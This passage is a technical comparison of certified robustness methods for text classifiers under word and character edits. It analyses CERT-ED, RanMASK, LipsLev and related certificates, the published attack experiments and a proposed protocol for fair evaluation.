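| "the movie" becomes "the new movie" | 1 | none | 4 |
| "together" becomes "to gether" | 2 | none | 1 |
| "to the" becomes "tothe" | 2 | none | 1 |

### Converting character edits into word edits

One character edit never costs more than two word edits, if words are the chunks between spaces and several spaces in a row count as one (own calculation). There are three cases:

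- An edit that involves no space alters one word, or creates or removes a one-letter word. This costs one word edit.
- Adding a space, or replacing a letter with one, at worst splits a word in two. This costs one substitution and one insertion.
- Removing a space, or replacing it with a letter, at worst joins two words. This costs one substitution and one deletion.

Any $r$ character edits therefore amount to at most $2r$ word edits, so a word-level Levenshtein radius of $2r$ covers them. The factor of two is necessary because an attacker can split $r$ different words into pieces that don't occur in the original, and each of the $2r$ pieces then needs its own word edit.

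At 90% deletion, CERT-ED has a median certified radius of three words on AG-News. This radius therefore protects at least half of the news items against any one character edit, and against any three character edits that do not add or remove a space.

Splitting words weakens the guarantee more than joining them does, because a split adds two words that the original text could not have produced and a join adds only one. In the 100-word example used to illustrate deletion smoothing, with a deletion rate of 0.9 and a lead of 0.9, the formula for mixed edits certifies five joins but only two splits (own calculation).

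A character-level certificate does not convert into a word-level one. A replacement word can be any length, so no character-level radius covers every single-word substitution. A radius of two characters does cover adding the word "a", which takes one letter and one space.

Huang and colleagues note in CERT-ED that their method can also use characters as tokens, which would directly give a radius in characters. Word pieces from a language model's own tokenizer would be a less convenient unit. If a tokenizer keeps "movie" whole but breaks "mov1e" into "mov", "1" and "e", one typo counts as three edits.

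### Spaces and Hamming certificates

Zeng and colleagues present RanMASK as a defence against both word substitutions and character-level perturbations. Its certificate applies to typos inside words, and a radius of 1 covers both "w0rthwhile" and "w0rthwh1l3".

The claim fails when an edit adds or removes a space. Changing "together" to "to gether" inserts only one character, but it adds a word to the text, so RanMASK's certificate no longer applies at any radius.

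A second edit can restore the word count, but the words between the two edits still shift. "We went together to the cinema" and "We went to gether tothe cinema" both have six words and are two character edits apart. They differ at three word positions, so RanMASK needs a radius of 3. Each further word between the split and the join adds one position (own calculation).

### A certificate counted in characters

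Abad Rocamora and colleagues call their deterministic method LipsLev. It uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Let $g(x)$ be the margin, meaning the score of the predicted label minus the score of another label. If one character edit can change the margin by at most $G$, then $r$ edits can change it by at most $rG$, and the certified radius is

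$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{g(x)}{G} \right\rfloor,$$

taking the smallest value over all the other labels. This needs only one run of the network, compared with thousands for smoothing.

The small network represents each character as a vector of 150 numbers. A single convolutional layer slides a window, ten characters wide for AG-News, along the text and computes 100 features at each position. The network sets negative features to zero, sums each feature over the whole text, and converts the 100 totals into a score for each label. Summing over positions lets it accept texts of any length.

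For this network, the published constant is a product of three factors:

$$G = \lVert w_y - w_{y'} \rVert \cdot M(K) \cdot M(E).$$

- $M(E)$ is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater. It limits how much one edit can change the sequence of vectors.
- $M(K)$ adds up the sizes of the layer's weights over all positions in the window, because a changed character appears once at each of them.
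- $\lVert w_y - w_{y'} \rVert$ measures how strongly the 100 totals affect the margin between the two labels.

The method can measure these sizes with any of three norms, and the choice affects training.

Ordinary training makes $G$ far too large for certification. On SST-2, ordinarily trained networks reached 86.1% to 89.0% accuracy on held-out data, but $G$ was between 129 and 2,850 and LipsLev certified nothing. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer by its own constant during training, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below. LipsLev could then certify 7.2% to 10.7% of texts in the same test, but accuracy fell to 62.8% to 66.6%. Adding layers reduced both accuracy and the share of texts certified.

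On AG-News, LipsLev verified 38.80% of texts at one character edit and 13.93% at two, using networks with a clean accuracy of 74.80%. An exhaustive check found that 62.07% of texts were safe at one edit.

### Interval bound propagation with insertions and deletions

Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended interval bound propagation to texts of varying length by constructing the box, which gives a range for each number, at a later stage of the network. They ran the network on every text within one edit, up to the point where it adds up the features. The totals form a list of 100 numbers whatever the text's length, so one box can enclose the totals of all the variants. Interval bound propagation then uses that box to bound the scores.

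Interval bound propagation, extended to Levenshtein distance, takes about as long as checking every variant and gives a weaker answer. On the networks with 74.80% accuracy, the exhaustive check took 29 seconds per text, interval bound propagation 32 seconds, and LipsLev about a hundredth of a second. The extension also works only for one edit, because a box for one edit can be scaled up to cover more only if all the edits are substitutions.

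The table shows the highest share of texts that each method certified under any of the three norms.

| Dataset | Interval bound propagation, one edit | LipsLev, one edit | LipsLev, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 29.10% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 33.94% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| IMDB | 61.50% | 31.37% | 6.80% |
| Fake-News | 91.33% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

Interval bound propagation certified more texts than LipsLev under every norm on SST-2 and IMDB, and fewer under every norm on AG-News. The two methods tied on Fake-News, where the test used only 50 articles because the slower methods took over 16 minutes per article. All the networks were trained with LipsLev's procedure, so interval bound propagation might do better on networks trained for it.

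### An error in the LipsLev bound

The published constant is correct for substitutions but can be too small for insertions and deletions (own calculation). In one example, the alphabet is A and B, with values 1 and 0, and the window is ten characters long. The layer has weight +1 on the last position and −1 on the first, so its one feature is 1 when the window ends in A and doesn't begin with A, and 0 otherwise. $M(K) = 2$ and $M(E) = 1$, and the total counts once towards the margin, so $G = 2$.

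On the 20-letter text ABAB…AB, the feature adds up to 10, because every A has either a B or empty space nine places before it. Inserting a B in the middle puts an A nine places before every A in the second half except the last, so the total drops to 6. This single edit changes the margin by 4, twice what the bound allows.

This can produce a false certificate. If a second feature counts the As and subtracts 0.65 from the margin for each one, the margin is 10 − 6.5 = 3.5 before the edit and 6 − 6.5 = −0.5 after it. Under the maximum norm, $G$ is 2 × 1.65 = 3.3, and LipsLev certifies a radius of 1 even though the edit changes the label.

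The mistake is in the proof's convolutional-layer step. The distance between two sequences requires a single alignment, but the proof in effect uses the best alignment for each position in the window separately.

Multiplying $G$ by $\frac{q+1}{2}$, where $q$ is the window width, is always enough to repair the certificate. An inserted character appears in $q$ new windows, which replace $q-1$ old ones. Each old window can be paired with a new one that matches it on one side of the insertion. For the better choice of side, the differences between paired windows add up to at most $\frac{q-1}{2} M(K) M(E)$, and the unpaired window adds at most $M(K) M(E)$. For a window of ten characters, the factor is 5.5.

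The repair can greatly reduce the share of articles verified. In a larger Fake-News test with 1,000 articles, LipsLev verified 88.93% at one edit, 24.13% at five and 15.83% at six under one of the norms. With the larger constant, only between 15.83% and 24.13% would still be verified at one edit. A sharper analysis might recover some of the difference.

The published one-edit figures never exceed those of the exhaustive check, so the experiments show no sign of false certificates. Trained networks may rarely behave like the example. There was no exhaustive check at two edits, so the 13.93% for AG-News is unproven.

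### Are LipsLev's guarantees smaller?

In AdaptDel, Huang and colleagues describe the accuracy and guarantees of LipsLev as "significantly smaller" than those of their smoothing approach. They don't mention that LipsLev measures edits in characters, while their own experiments measure them in words. LipsLev also used one-layer networks trained from scratch, whereas AdaptDel used RoBERTa. LipsLev's certificates are meant to hold with certainty, but the smoothing certificates hold with 95% confidence.

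Converting the units supports the remark on AG-News, which both LipsLev and CERT-ED used. With 80% deletion, CERT-ED has a median radius of two words, which covers any single-character edit on at least half of the texts, compared with 38.80% for LipsLev (own calculation). This comparison still does not separate the effect of the certificate from that of the much stronger model.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues kept the model the same by applying RS-Del to their own character networks. They deleted 90% of the characters. These are the results for the networks with the best AG-News accuracy and their SST-2 counterparts:

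| Dataset | Measure | LipsLev | RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | Clean accuracy | 74.80% | 48.20% |
| | Verified at one edit | 38.80% | 4.60% |
| | Verified at two edits | 13.93% | 0.90% |
| SST-2 | Clean accuracy | 69.95% | 59.17% |
| | Verified at one edit | 14.57% | 22.40% |
| | Verified at two edits | 0.73% | 4.86% |

LipsLev does far better on AG-News, and RS-Del does far better on SST-2. But the networks in this test appear not to have been retrained on shortened texts. CERT-ED and AdaptDel train the base classifier on such texts, because a model not trained on them usually classifies them badly. An AG-News item has about 240 characters, and a typical shortened copy in this test kept only about 24 of them, scattered through the text.

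The test is therefore weak evidence of what deletion smoothing can achieve on characters. CERT-ED's advantage on AG-News may likewise come mostly from RoBERTa. LipsLev can't use that model, because its bound covers neither transformers nor tokenizers that merge characters into larger pieces.

### Restricted vocabularies

The list of permitted replacements can matter as much as the unit of edit. The synonym certificates of Jia and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues cover attacks that replace every word in a text with a permitted synonym, whereas RanMASK and CERT-ED limit the number of changed words but allow any replacement.

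Neither a Hamming certificate nor a synonym certificate implies the other. A Hamming radius of 3 covers synonym swaps in up to three words, while a synonym certificate can cover swaps in all 200 words of a review. But it doesn't cover even one typo unless the misspelled word is on its synonym list, so its guaranteed Hamming radius is 0 when any replacement is allowed.

Character substitutions can similarly be restricted to keyboard typos. One of the two groups that introduced interval bound propagation for text in 2019 allowed each character to be replaced only by one on a neighbouring key. Under this restriction, according to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, an AG-News item has at most 722 variants at distance 1, compared with up to 85,686 when any character may be inserted, deleted or substituted. On SST-2, the maximums are 206 and 33,742.

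A keyboard certificate of radius 1 covers less than 1% as many texts as a character-level Levenshtein certificate of radius 1, although both could be described as protection against one character edit. The small set of keyboard variants also made training practical, because the network could process every variant of a text, which is too slow with tens of thousands of variants.

A restricted list of character substitutions makes sense for accidental changes, but a deliberate attacker has no reason to keep to it. Someone typing in a hurry hits neighbouring keys, so a certificate for those errors doesn't need to cover the rest of the alphabet.

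### Distances between word vectors

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, certify four operations with four different kinds of noise. Their radii don't count edited words directly, except in part for deletions:

| Operation | What the radius limits |
|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Sum of the ranks of the synonyms used |
| Reordering | Total number of places that the words move |
| Insertion | Total movement, and the distance between the old and new word vectors |
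| Deletion | Total movement, and the number of deleted words |

Synonyms are ranked by closeness in meaning, with rank 1 the closest. A radius of 200 on a 50-word sentence allows an attacker to replace each word with any of its four closest synonyms. The same radius also allows the attacker to replace only a few words with more distant synonyms.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 500 texts from each of three datasets, with two types of network. On AG-News with BERT and the lowest noise, they report certified accuracies of 92.8% for substitution, 95.6% for reordering, 93.6% for insertion and 94.6% for deletion. For substitution, the method beat SAFER in 17 of 18 settings, although they claim it did so in all 18.

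These percentages include every text that the classifier labels correctly and certifies, however small the radius, so the 94.6% for deletion does not mean that 94.6% of news items are guaranteed to keep their label when a word is deleted.

#### The conversion to edit distance

CERT-ED proves that Text-CRS has an edit radius of 0 for texts of more than two words, and the proof covers both insertions and deletions. Huang and colleagues, who wrote the proof, developed a rival method. AdaptDel cites the same proof, but all four of its authors also wrote CERT-ED. The result therefore deserves separate checks for insertions and deletions.

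It holds for insertions. An inserted word changes the contents of at least one of the slots where Text-CRS places words. To cover any possible word, the radius must be at least the greatest distance between two word vectors. Huang and colleagues report that all the published radii are smaller than this.

Zhang and colleagues' figures also show that the coverage is limited. With a radius of 2, the BERT model withstands about 53% of random insertions drawn from the five closest words, but about 11% of those drawn from the 50 closest.

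For deletions, the proof depends on the limit on total movement and has two weaknesses (own calculation). First, it assumes that the text fills every slot. Text-CRS pads shorter texts, and its movement limit grows with the number of slots, not the number of words. For a 38-word text in 128 slots, the limit that Huang and colleagues assume rises to 128. Deleting the first word requires a movement of 74, which is then within reach if the votes are clear enough.

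The second weakness is that the movement limit isn't needed. When Text-CRS certifies deletions, it shuffles all the slots uniformly at random, so the original order of the words has no effect on the votes, and the classifier withstands any reordering.

Only the deleted words then matter. The noise blanks each word with probability $p$, so it blanks all $r$ deleted words in a share $p^r$ of the copies of the original. After shuffling, those copies have the same distribution as copies of the shortened text. With a lead of $L$ over the runner-up, the prediction is safe while

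$$p^r > 1 - L.$$

The same condition applies to deletion smoothing when the attacker can only delete. At $p = 0.7$, the highest noise level Zhang and colleagues used, a lead of 0.9 certifies a text that fits in the slots against any six deletions (own calculation).

Huang and colleagues are therefore right that the published Text-CRS formulas give no edit-distance guarantee for long texts that fill the slots. The smoothed classifier itself can still have a useful deletion radius, but its insertion radius is 0, so it is unsuitable for a full Levenshtein comparison.

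### Radius as a share of text length

Three changed words matter more in a headline than in a long article. Dividing the radius by the length of the text accounts for this. The table shows this ratio for CERT-ED at 90% deletion, using the median radius and the average length (own calculation).

| Dataset | Average words | Median radius | Share of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 3 | 7.9% |
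| Spam-assassin | 228 | 6 | 2.6% |
| LUN | 270 | 6 | 2.2% |
| SatNews | 385 | 5 | 1.3% |
| IMDB | 231 | 2 | 0.9% |

AG-News has the second-smallest radius but by far the largest share. Part of this comes from the method, because at 90% deletion the radius can't exceed six words at any length. Six words is 16% of a 38-word text but only 1.6% of a 385-word one. A comparison that required protection against changes to 5% of the words would need a radius of 19 for a 385-word article, but the limit is 13 even at 95% deletion.

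Longer texts are often easier to certify against a fixed number of edits. On AG-News, the texts that LipsLev verified at one edit averaged 259 characters, and the others averaged 228. The exhaustive check showed a similar gap (248 versus 221), so the longer texts really were more robust. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character changes the meaning of a long text less. Their networks also sum features over the whole text, which can give longer texts larger margins.

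Whether to measure edits as a share of the text or as a count depends on the attack. If the edits must preserve meaning, the share is often more relevant, because a long review can take more edits than a short one without changing its meaning. If a spammer only has to add a few harmless words, the count matters more, because typing ten words takes the same effort in a short email as in a long one.

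Expressing edits as a share of the text doesn't remove the difference between units. Two character edits change about 0.8% of the characters in an average AG-News item, but they can alter two of its 38 words, or 5%. If each edit splits a different word, they count as four word edits, or 11% (own calculation).

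## What attack experiments add

A successful attack produces an altered text that changes the classifier's prediction, whereas a certificate proves that certain altered texts do not change it. Attack experiments are also the main evidence on how RanMASK handles inserted words, since its certificate does not cover insertions.

### Bounds from both sides

Robust accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test texts that a classifier labels correctly, along with every text in the ball of radius $r$ around them. It lies between two measurable quantities:

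$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy after an attack}.$$

Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe verification as computing "a sound lower bound on the robust accuracy". An attack gives an upper bound, because it tries only some of the texts in the ball and may miss the ones that change the label. A weak attack therefore gives a high upper bound, which can make a fragile classifier look robust.

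The upper bound applies only if the attack stays inside the ball. An attack that inserts a word doesn't test robustness under Hamming distance. If an attack succeeds with two substitutions, it rules out robustness at radius 2 for that input under both Hamming and Levenshtein distance.

An attack with no edit limit can push accuracy below the certified figure. At 90% masking, RanMASK certifies at least half of the AG-News items against four substitutions, but BERT-Attack, which only substitutes words, left 45.1% of items correctly classified. Both figures can be right because the attack could change more than four words.

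### CERT-ED against RanMASK under attack

In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues ran five published attacks on 1,000 test texts drawn from each of the five datasets. Clare and BAE-I can insert words, BERT-Attack and TextFooler substitute them, and DeepWordBug alters characters inside them. Both smoothed classifiers used 90% noise and classified each text by a vote over 100 noisy copies.

In a direct attack, the attacker queries the target model and sees its confidence. In a transferred attack, the attacker fools an unprotected RoBERTa model and then submits the same altered text to the smoothed model. The table shows the AG-News results for direct attacks.

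| Accuracy on AG-News | Unprotected | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.5% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| Clare | 29.5% | 77.3% | 67.9% |
| BAE-I | 58.5% | 79.6% | 78.1% |
| BERT-Attack | 29.0% | 45.1% | 54.4% |
| TextFooler | 22.1% | 48.5% | 56.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 43.5% | 47.7% | 56.9% |

RanMASK did better against the two attacks that can insert words, which its certificate does not cover, and worse against the three its certificate covers. The gap under BAE-I is within sampling error, but the 9.4 percentage point gap under Clare is not.

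The results split similarly on the other datasets. CERT-ED did better in all 15 direct tests with BERT-Attack, TextFooler and DeepWordBug. With Clare and BAE-I, RanMASK did better on AG-News, IMDB and Spam-assassin, while CERT-ED did better on LUN and SatNews.

Huang and colleagues report that CERT-ED was more robust than RanMASK in 38 of 50 settings, 20 with direct attacks and 18 with transferred attacks. Their table of direct results shows CERT-ED ahead in only 19, so the total should be 37. One of these 37, the Clare attack on SatNews, doesn't measure robustness because every attack ran out of time against both methods. The reported 93.2% for CERT-ED and 91.2% for RanMASK are their accuracies on unaltered texts.

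Some of the transferred results are based on very few texts. The percentages for Clare on Spam-assassin are consistent with a set of 59 emails, of which RanMASK classified 54 correctly after the attack and CERT-ED 53 (own calculation). Counting the settings each method wins gives this one-email difference the same weight as CERT-ED's 9.3-point lead under BERT-Attack on AG-News.

### Did the time limit cause the reversal?

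Huang and colleagues attribute RanMASK's lead over CERT-ED under Clare and BAE-I to RanMASK's slower speed. They stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as failed. CERT-ED answers about three times as fast because it classifies shorter copies of the text, so an attacker can try more edits against it within the time limit. On AG-News, Clare made an average of 4,253 queries to RanMASK and 8,891 to CERT-ED.

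Clare also had a limit of 10,000 queries. At the speed measured during certification, RanMASK could process about 7,600 queries on an AG-News item in ten minutes, and CERT-ED about 12,700 (own calculation). Clare could therefore reach its query limit against CERT-ED but probably not against RanMASK.

The attack times on IMDB support the explanation. Clare ran for an average of 527 seconds against RanMASK and 504 against CERT-ED, close to the 600-second limit. Most Clare and BAE-I attacks on RanMASK timed out. TextFooler took 302 and 173 seconds, respectively, so the limit interfered less, and CERT-ED outperformed RanMASK against this attack.

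The transferred attacks on AG-News are also consistent with this. The target's speed doesn't affect them, and RanMASK's lead under Clare shrinks to 0.14 points (90.41% against 90.27%). This is weaker evidence than a direct attack would give, because the altered texts were designed to fool a different model.

The AG-News results fit less well. CERT-ED is only 1.7 times as fast as RanMASK there, the smallest difference in speed of the five datasets, yet RanMASK's lead under Clare is one of the two largest. Masking may also resist insertions in practice. Suppose RanMASK's base classifier ignored the mask symbols. If an attacker adds one word to a 38-word item, RanMASK still keeps four words per copy, and the new word is among them in only 10% of copies. The other copies would give the base classifier the same input as copies of the original, so the winner's vote share could fall by at most 0.103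 (own calculation). This does not give a certificate, because a real network may respond to the number or position of the masks.

Extra queries can also help an attacker by chance. Suppose the winning label has a true vote share of 0.6 and a single rival has the other 0.4. With 100 copies, the rival gets more votes about 1.7% of the time. If each query draws fresh copies, 1,000 queries would produce about 17 such flips even if the edits had no effect (own calculation). These flips are sampling errors, not failures of the smoothed classifier, and repeating the vote with several thousand copies would expose most of them.

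### The 2025 rerun

In an appendix to AdaptDel, Huang and colleagues repeated the five attacks, limiting every method to 3,000 queries and two hours per text. At RanMASK's certification speed, 3,000 queries on an IMDB review take about 13 minutes (own calculation), so the time limit should rarely have affected the results. The rerun used 200 texts from each of three datasets. The table compares IMDB accuracy after each attack in the two experiments.

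| Attack on IMDB | RanMASK, 2024 | CERT-ED, 2024 | RanMASK, rerun | CERT-ED, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clare | 85.5% | 82.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| BAE-I | 81.9% | 71.1% | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 52.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 58.0% |
| TextFooler | 53.0% | 54.0% | 43.0% | 53.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 45.9% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 54.0% |

RanMASK's lead of 10.8 points under BAE-I disappeared, and its lead under Clare shrank to a single review. RanMASK's accuracy under Clare fell by 17.5 points even though the new query limit was lower, which strongly suggests that the ten-minute limit had been stopping attacks that would have succeeded. The time limit had also inflated CERT-ED's accuracy under Clare, which fell by 14.8 points.

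CERT-ED was ahead of RanMASK in 14 of 15 tests across the three datasets. Most of the differences are small for samples of 200, which give a figure near 68% a margin of error of about ±6.5 points (own calculation).

The rerun did not include AG-News, so RanMASK's 9.4-point lead there remains unexplained. Repeating that test with equal queries and no time limit would show whether the lead comes from the model's slowness or from masking itself. It would not show which classifier is more robust, because both results would still be upper bounds that a better attack could lower by different amounts.

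An equal query limit suits an attacker who can send only a limited number of requests to an online service, but other rules are also reasonable. An attacker who runs a copy of the model is limited by computing time instead, and a slow defence makes the attack take longer. The same defence also slows the defender's processing of every ordinary text.

#### Robust to one attack, broken by another

The rerun also included FreeLB, which trains a model on slightly perturbed word vectors and offers no certificate. On IMDB, it had the highest accuracy of the four methods under Clare (73.5%) and BAE-I (73.0%), but its accuracy fell to 10.0% under TextFooler and 6.0% under BERT-Attack. FreeLB would therefore rank first in a test limited to Clare and BAE-I, although it was the most vulnerable of the four to substitutions.

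AdaptDel's larger certificates did not make it visibly harder to attack. On Spam-assassin, its mean certified radius is 24% larger than CERT-ED's, but its accuracy ranged from 93.5% to 94.5% across the five attacks, compared with 94.5% to 95.0% for CERT-ED. Huang and colleagues point out that they tuned the deletion rate for the worst case, which these attacks do not necessarily find.

### Malware attacks far outside the certificate

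In RS-Del, Huang and colleagues tested byte deletion against five published attacks on malware detectors. HField and HDOS edit parts of the file header that don't affect how the program runs. Disp moves blocks of code to a new section, Slack overwrites unused bytes, and GAMMA appends sections copied from harmless programs. Huang and colleagues count six attacks because they ran Disp twice, once with access to the network's internals (white-box) and once with access only to its outputs (black-box).

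The table shows the results on 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2. An attack succeeded on a file if at least one of five attempts made the detector label it harmless. The distances are median Levenshtein distances.

| Attack | Distance | Success, unprotected | Success, RS-Del direct | Success, RS-Del transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HField | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| HDOS | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
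| Disp, black-box | 17.2 KB | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Disp, white-box | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% | 0.4% |
| Slack | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% | 2.9% |
| GAMMA | 2.10 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% | 99.6% |

Huang and colleagues state that four of the six attacks went well beyond the distance they can certify. The model they attacked used 97% deletion, which limits its certified radius to 22 bytes. Disp's median distance is almost 800 times that, and GAMMA's is about 95,000 times. They also say that the two header attacks tend to fall within their certificates, but HDOS's median of 58 bytes also exceeds this model's radius. Only the models with at least 99% deletion can certify that many edits.

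HField is the only attack that typically stayed within the certified distance, and it evaded even the unprotected detector on only about three files (own calculation). The experiment therefore mostly measures how well deletion smoothing withstands changes much larger than the certificates cover, and hardly tests the certificates themselves.

The results at those distances are mixed. Smoothing lowered white-box Disp's success rate by 17 percentage points but raised Slack's by 27. On the second malware dataset, VTFeed, the pattern reversed for the two strongest attacks, with Slack's success rate falling from 96.0% to 43.9% and GAMMA's rising from 76.2% to 100%. Huang and colleagues suspect that both attacks change so much of the file that they obscure the signs of malware.

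White-box Disp may have succeeded less often partly because it was a weaker attack. Disp and Slack follow the network's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output, but a majority vote has no useful gradient. Huang and colleagues therefore based the attacks on an average of the network's probabilities, which only approximates the classifier under attack.

A failed attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is. GAMMA fooled RS-Del on 54.1% of the Sleipnir2 files when it attacked RS-Del directly, compared with 99.2% for the unprotected detector. But files that GAMMA had prepared against the unprotected detector fooled RS-Del 99.6% of the time. An attacker could submit those files instead, so smoothing gave almost no protection against GAMMA on this dataset.

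## Setting up a fair comparison

Most of the disagreement over RanMASK and CERT-ED comes from choices outside the proofs, such as which edits to count and which noise level to report. The procedure below settles those choices in the order they arise.

### Write down the threat models first

Each threat model needs a full-sentence description, for example: "Starting from the clean text, the attacker may insert, delete or substitute up to three words, and a new word may be any string without spaces." That sentence states the operations, the unit, the vocabulary, the direction and the budget. If any of these is missing, a radius of 3 could mean several different guarantees.

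The direction of the edits is the easiest detail to overlook. In a November 2026 experiment, discussed below, the proof covers deleted words, but the result is reported as protection against inserted words.

Researchers should choose the threat models and a few budgets, such as one, three and five edits, before they see any results. Otherwise they can pick the settings in which their own method does best, even without meaning to.

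### Convert with the direct formula where there is one

Every method then gets a figure under every threat model. That figure comes from containment only where the method has no direct proof for those edits. At a 90% deletion rate, CERT-ED's median radius on AG-News is 3, which by containment covers three insertions or three deletions. The direct formulas, applied to the same votes, give four insertions or between seven and 11 deletions (own calculation).

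A zero should mean that the method proves nothing for those edits. Unpublished figures need a different mark, or readers will confuse a certificate that cannot cover insertions with one that nobody has tested on them.

### Hold everything else fixed

The methods should share a base classifier and a set of test texts. Where they can't, as with LipsLev and RoBERTa, the experiment compares whole systems and gives little evidence about the certificates alone.

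Equal training effort is harder to define. In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues stopped training when the validation loss had not improved for 25 passes through the data. On AG-News, RanMASK's model took 105 passes and 13.9 hours, and CERT-ED's took 100 passes and 6.4 hours (own calculation). Limiting both to 6.4 hours would have stopped RanMASK's model about halfway, so it is fairer to use the same stopping rule and report the hours. Huang and colleagues also used the same default optimizer settings for every model. It would be safer to try the same number of settings for each method and to repeat failed runs, such as RanMASK's on IMDB at 95% masking.

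The number of sampled copies and the confidence level affect some radii much more than others. The table shows the radii at 90% deletion for a text whose sampled copies all get the same label (own calculation).

| Copies | Confidence | Levenshtein radius | Radius if the attacker only deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95% | 6 | 61 |
| 4,000 | 99.9% | 6 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 6 | 48 |

A paper that reports deletion radii from 4,000 copies would therefore appear to beat one that used 1,000, with no difference between the classifiers.

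A fair comparison also needs a rule for counting abstentions. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly, mislabels 50 and abstains on 50. Its accuracy is 90% if abstentions count in the total and 94.7% if they are excluded. Counting them is stricter and prevents a method from raising its accuracy by abstaining on hard texts. When the copies used to choose the label disagree with those used to certify it, Huang and colleagues keep the first label and record a radius of zero. This is also reasonable if the same rule is applied to every method.

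### Tune the noise separately and plot the whole curve

The best noise percentage may differ between masking and deletion. On AG-News, CERT-ED's median radius is 0 at 50% deletion and 3 at 90%. Raising deletion from 90% to 95% lowers accuracy by four points without changing the median radius. At 99%, accuracy drops to 25.05%, no better than guessing among four topics. Researchers should test the same number of noise levels for each method on validation texts, with the same limit on lost accuracy, and evaluate only the chosen level on the test set.

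The main result should be a curve of certified accuracy against the number of edits, with one panel for each threat model. CERT-ED and AdaptDel plot certified accuracy against cardinality instead, which makes it hard to read off how many edits a method withstands. In their paper of November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues report these points for CERT-ED on AG-News:

| Word edits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
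|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 91.0% | 84.7% | 75.2% | 60.3% | 38.2% | 14.5% |

The median radius of 3 does not show that coverage falls by more than half between four and five edits. No single classifier achieves a curve that joins the best points from several noise levels, because a deployed system has to run at one noise level.

### Compare text by text and by length

If two methods each certify 60% of the test texts, they may certify exactly the same texts, or they may overlap on as little as 20% of the test set (own calculation). Saving both radii for every text makes it possible to measure this overlap. It also makes it possible to count how often one certificate contains the other and how often neither does, which can't be worked out from medians.

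Comparing methods within length groups is useful because methods that tie overall can still differ on texts of a particular length. On IMDB at 90% noise, CERT-ED and RanMASK both have a median radius of 2. Among the longest quarter of reviews, which average 461 words, CERT-ED's median is 3 and RanMASK's is 2 (own calculation from the published counts). CERT-ED is also more accurate on these reviews, at 87.28% against 81.93%. In the second-longest quarter, which averages 216 words, RanMASK narrowly has the higher median.

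Cardinality can go in an appendix, with the vocabulary size stated, since it mostly restates the radius on a scale that text length distorts.

### A table for AG-News

The table below applies this procedure to published figures as far as possible. It shows certified accuracy, with cells marked "open" where the published results are insufficient. RanMASK and CERT-ED both use 90% noise.

| The attacker may | RanMASK | CERT-ED | LipsLev |
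|---|---|---|---|
| substitute 3 words | at least 50% | 60.3% | 0 |
| substitute 4 words | at least 50% | 38.2% | 0 |
| make any 3 word edits | 0 | 60.3% | 0 |
| insert 4 words | 0 | at least 60.3% | 0 |
| delete 7 words | 0 | at least 60.3% | 0 |
| replace 1 letter with another | at least 50% | 84.7% | 38.80% |
| replace 1 character, spaces included | 0 | at least 75.2% | 38.80% |
| make any 1 character edit | 0 | at least 75.2% | open |
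| make any 2 character edits | 0 | at least 38.2% | open |

RanMASK's figures come from its median radius of 4 in the rerun by Huang and colleagues. That median means only that at least half of the texts had a radius of 4 or more. The entry for four words is doubtful if the rerun used the estimated factor β.

The CERT-ED column uses the curve from Zargarbashi and colleagues. The insertion and deletion rows apply the direct formulas to that curve, and the last three rows count each character edit as up to two word edits (own calculation).

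LipsLev's figures for word edits are zero because a word can be any length. Its 38.80% is the figure Abad Rocamora and colleagues published for one character edit of any kind. The last two cells are left open because the published bound can fail for insertions and deletions. With the corrected constant, the figure for one edit can't exceed the 13.93% published for two.

Single-letter replacement is the only row in which all three methods certify robustness. Even there, the comparison is between whole systems rather than certification methods alone, because LipsLev's small networks are much less accurate on unaltered texts than the RoBERTa models used by the other two methods. LipsLev's test also used 1,000 texts instead of 7,600.

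### Three kinds of guarantee

The certificates behind the percentages in that table differ in certainty. LipsLev's substitution certificates are deterministic, while each certificate from RanMASK and CERT-ED holds with probability $1-\alpha$, here 95%. A third kind, which Zargarbashi and colleagues call marginal, limits only the average rate of wrong approvals over many texts.

A deterministic certificate meets the per-text standard, and a method that meets the per-text standard for every text also meets the average one. The reverse does not hold. One table can therefore include methods of different kinds if it uses the weakest guarantee among them and is labeled accordingly.

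Sometimes a user needs all the certificates to be correct at once. Dividing $\alpha$ by the number of texts achieves this, sometimes without reducing the certified radius. For 7,600 texts and 4,000 unanimous copies per text, the Levenshtein radius at 90% deletion stays at 6, while the radius against deletions falls from 61 to 48 (own calculation). An average guarantee cannot be strengthened this way because it does not apply to individual texts.

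### Proxy certificates

The reason to accept a weaker guarantee is cost. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the thousands of model runs behind a smoothing certificate with a cheap test, the proxy, which approves a text when the model is confident about one noisy copy of it. For an original text $x$ and the altered text $\tilde{x}$ that the system receives, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(\tilde{x}) \ne f(x)\}\cdot \text{approve}(\tilde{x})\big] \le \alpha.$$

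Over many texts, at most a share $\alpha$ both change their label and receive approval. For text, the method works as follows:

1. Run CERT-ED once on a set of $n$ unlabelled calibration texts and note which ones it fails to certify at radius $r$.
2. Draw one shortened copy of each text and record the model's confidence in the label.
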